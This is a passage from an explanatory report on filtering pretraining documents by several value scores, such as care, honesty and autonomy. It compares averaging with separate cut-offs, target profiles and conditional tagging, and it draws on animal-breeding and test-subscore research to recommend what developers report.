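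Quotas alone would select the guide, which qualifies on care, fairness and honesty, and might reject the leaflet, which has no outstanding score. A developer could set a minimum score to exclude the guide and reserve some space for documents with even scores. Even then, a mixture isn't necessarily better for training, as Wettig and colleagues found when they combined their four selections.

A quota can also limit failures. For example, the developer might allow at most one in every 1,000 kept documents to score below 2 on autonomy. Keeping a few low-scoring texts may be useful, because Maini and colleagues found that a model trained only on the safest text complied with harmful requests more often.

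### Evidence from animal breeding

Animal breeders faced the choice between a total score and separate cut-offs long before anyone scored documents. A farmer deciding which hens to breed from may have one that lays many eggs but is small. In 1942 Hazel and Lush compared three methods of selection, which S. S. Y. Young defines in *A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection*. Tandem selection improves one trait at a time over several generations. Independent culling applies a separate cut-off to each trait in the same generation. Index selection gives each animal a total score that weights the traits by importance.

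Hazel and Lush found the total score the most efficient. If a developer keeps a tenth of a corpus rated on four independent values, selecting by the mean raises each value by 0.88 standard deviations. Separate cut-offs that keep the same number of documents must each pass 56% of the documents, and they raise each value by only 0.70. Young extended the comparison to correlated traits and traits of unequal importance, and found that the total score was never less efficient than separate cut-offs, although its advantage shrank when selection was stricter.

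The result follows almost directly from the breeders' goal, which was to maximise an animal's net merit, a weighted sum of its traits. If extra eggs make up for a smaller body, the best hens are those with the highest sum, and a cut-off on size will reject some of them. But a developer who doesn't accept that kindness makes up for coercion has a different goal, so the total score's efficiency is no longer a reason to use it. In the calculation above, when documents are kept by their mean, about 16% of them score below the corpus average on autonomy. With separate cut-offs, none scores more than 0.16 standard deviations below it.

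The formulas also assume that traits follow a normal distribution. Finney (1962), in *Genetic gains under three methods of selection*, generalised them and warned that they overestimate later gains once selection has made the distribution clearly non-normal. Document scores are often non-normal before any selection, with most texts at one or two grades and a few serious violations far below. The breeders' numbers are therefore a rough guide to how many documents each rule will exclude.

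Tandem selection has no close counterpart in document selection, because documents don't reproduce. Filtering a fixed corpus for care, then for fairness, then for honesty is the same as applying three separate cut-offs.

### Distance to a target profile

All of these rules treat a higher score as better, which makes little sense for values that oppose each other. A developer who uses Schwartz's ten values may want a model with a moderate regard for both tradition and independence. *Do LLMs Have Values?* therefore proposes a target made up of a desired level for each of the ten values. The developer scores every document on the same values, keeps those within a chosen distance of the target, and reduces the number of documents that would move the model away from it.

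The proposal uses this method as a last resort, for values that don't change enough with a different prompt, step-by-step reasoning or fine-tuning. Of 20 combinations of model and value, only tradition in Qwen2.5-7B met this condition. These three methods failed again on a second dataset, and the paper counts this as a successful prediction that the value needs further pretraining. But it reports no pretraining run, so it hasn't shown that selecting documents by their distance to a target would change the model. It also lacks a way to score documents on the ten values, because its formula works only on answers to survey questions.

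Distance from a target counts overshooting and undershooting equally. With a target of 4 on care, fairness, honesty and autonomy, a document that scores 5 on everything is as far away as one that scores 3 on everything. Raising the target to 5 fixes that, but then the guide is as far away as the document that scores 3 on everything.

When documents are rated on many values, few are close to any target. If documents vary independently on four values and the target is the corpus average, 9% of documents lie within one standard deviation of it, and with ten values 0.017% do. The kept set can match the target on average even if no single document does, for example by including both devout and rebellious writers, and a model can learn from both. A developer who wants balance across the corpus should probably set the target for the whole kept set and let individual documents vary.

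### Tagging documents without discarding them

Another option is to keep every document and tell the model how each one scored. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tested this method, called conditional training, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They put a "good" or "bad" marker before each piece of training text, depending on its score, and the model learned to predict text given the marker. To get good text later, they started the model off with the "good" marker.

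Separate experiments used scores for offensive language, personal information and badly formatted code. Conditional training reduced unwanted output by up to a factor of ten while maintaining the model's performance on other tasks. It balanced these two goals better than the other methods tested, including discarding low-scoring text. The models were small even by the standards of the time.

Maini and colleagues later used a similar idea in safety pretraining. They inserted a marker into harmful passages so that the model learned to predict the marker where harm was likely. During generation, they steered the model away from continuations that made the marker more probable. Together with their other measures, this lowered compliance with harmful requests to 8.4%, compared with 38.8% for the model trained on unselected text.

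For several values, the training objective would be to predict each token from the text before it and four tags:

loss = −Σ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens, care tag, fairness tag, honesty tag, autonomy tag)

The guide would carry high tags for care, fairness and honesty and a low tag for autonomy, and the leaflet would carry high tags for all four. When using the model, the developer would set all four tags to high. In principle, the model could then learn tenderness from the guide without learning that overruling people is acceptable. Nobody seems to have published a test of this with separate moral values.

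The main difficulty is that some combinations of values are rare. Four values with two levels each make 16 combinations, and with five levels each they make 625. If nearly all caring texts in the corpus are also honest, the model has few examples from which to learn the difference between the two tags. Strong correlations between values, which make averaging less harmful, would make separate tags harder to learn. The model would also still be able to write manipulative text, and anyone who controls the tags could request it.

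### When a separate score adds information

Keeping four scores apart is pointless if the separate scores are mostly noise. Test publishers face the same problem when they report, say, an algebra subscore next to a total mathematics score. Feinberg and Wainer (2014) write in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value* that a subscore isn't worth reporting if it is too unreliable to believe or adds no information beyond the total.

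In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, Haberman (2008) proposed a test that combines the two conditions. Each document has a true honesty score, the average it would get over endless repeated ratings. A researcher can estimate this true score from the observed honesty score or from the total. The observed honesty score adds value if it predicts the true score with a smaller mean squared error than the total does.

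For both estimates, the researcher calculates the share of the variance in true honesty that they account for. For the honesty score, this is its reliability, R. If k standardised scores all have the same reliability, and every pair has an observed correlation of r, the share for the total is

R × (1 + (k − 1)r/R)² / (k × (1 + (k − 1)r))

An earlier example had four values with a reliability of 0.65 and an observed correlation of 0.55. The total then accounts for 77% of the variance in true honesty and the honesty score for only 65%, so a developer would estimate honesty better from the total. With an observed correlation of 0.3, the total accounts for 49% and the honesty score is the better guide. The formula also gives the reliability that each score needs:

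| Observed correlation between four values | Reliability needed for a separate score to add value |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | Above 0.51 |
| 0.55 | Above 0.73 |
| 0.8 | Above 0.89 |

These requirements are demanding for a single run of a language model. Sinharay (2010) reviewed results from real tests and ran a detailed simulation in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, and likewise concluded that subscores must meet strict standards of reliability and correlation.

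In a 2005 report with the same title, Haberman also considered estimates that combine a subscore with the total. These are at least as accurate on average as either alone, but they can be badly wrong for the documents that matter most here. Suppose the guide is 1.5 standard deviations above average on care, fairness and honesty, and 3 below on autonomy. With a reliability of 0.65 and correlations of 0.55, its estimated true autonomy is 1.95 standard deviations below average using the autonomy score alone, but only 0.4 below using all four scores with the best weights. The high scores pull the low one up, much as a halo effect does, and the guide would pass a floor set at one standard deviation below average.

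Haberman's test compares estimates across the whole corpus, so rare documents hardly affect the result. An autonomy score could fail the test and still be the only sign that something is wrong with the guide. Developers can use the test to decide whether to rank documents by a separate score, but before they drop a floor, they should have people check a sample of the documents it rejects.

### What to report

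Whatever rule a developer chooses, other people can judge it only if they can see what it did to each value. A useful report would contain four things:

1. **The score vectors.** The developer publishes all the scores for each document, including the rejected ones, with an identifier such as a web address or a hash. For 322 million documents and four whole-number scores, the scores themselves take up about 1.3 gigabytes.
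2. **The correlation matrix before and after selection.** The "before" matrix should come from a random sample taken before any filtering. The change depends on the rule. If four values are independent, selecting the top tenth by mean gives them a correlation of −0.26 in the kept set, while separate thresholds leave it at 0.
3. **The reliability of each dimension.** The developer scores a sample again with several wordings of the rubric, and reports a range for each value. An average over the values could hide one that is mostly noise.
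4. **The share of kept documents that fail on each value.** The developer states in advance what counts as failing, such as an autonomy score below 2, and gives the number of documents as well as the percentage.

The last figure needs fresh ratings. If a developer rejects everything with an autonomy score below 2, no kept document fails by those same scores, even if the rater missed thousands of manipulative texts. People, or a different model with a different prompt, should rate a random sample of the kept set. If one document in 500 fails, a sample of 5,000 will contain about ten failures, which is enough to estimate the failure rate roughly, and someone can read them all.

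Skytland and colleagues share their benchmark's component scores only with vetted researchers, because developers might otherwise train their models to do well on particular components. The risk is smaller for document scores because most web pages were written before a rubric could influence them, but it could grow if publishers began writing pages to get into training data. A developer worried about this could publish the scores and keep the exact wording of the prompts private, though outsiders would then find it harder to check what the scores mean.
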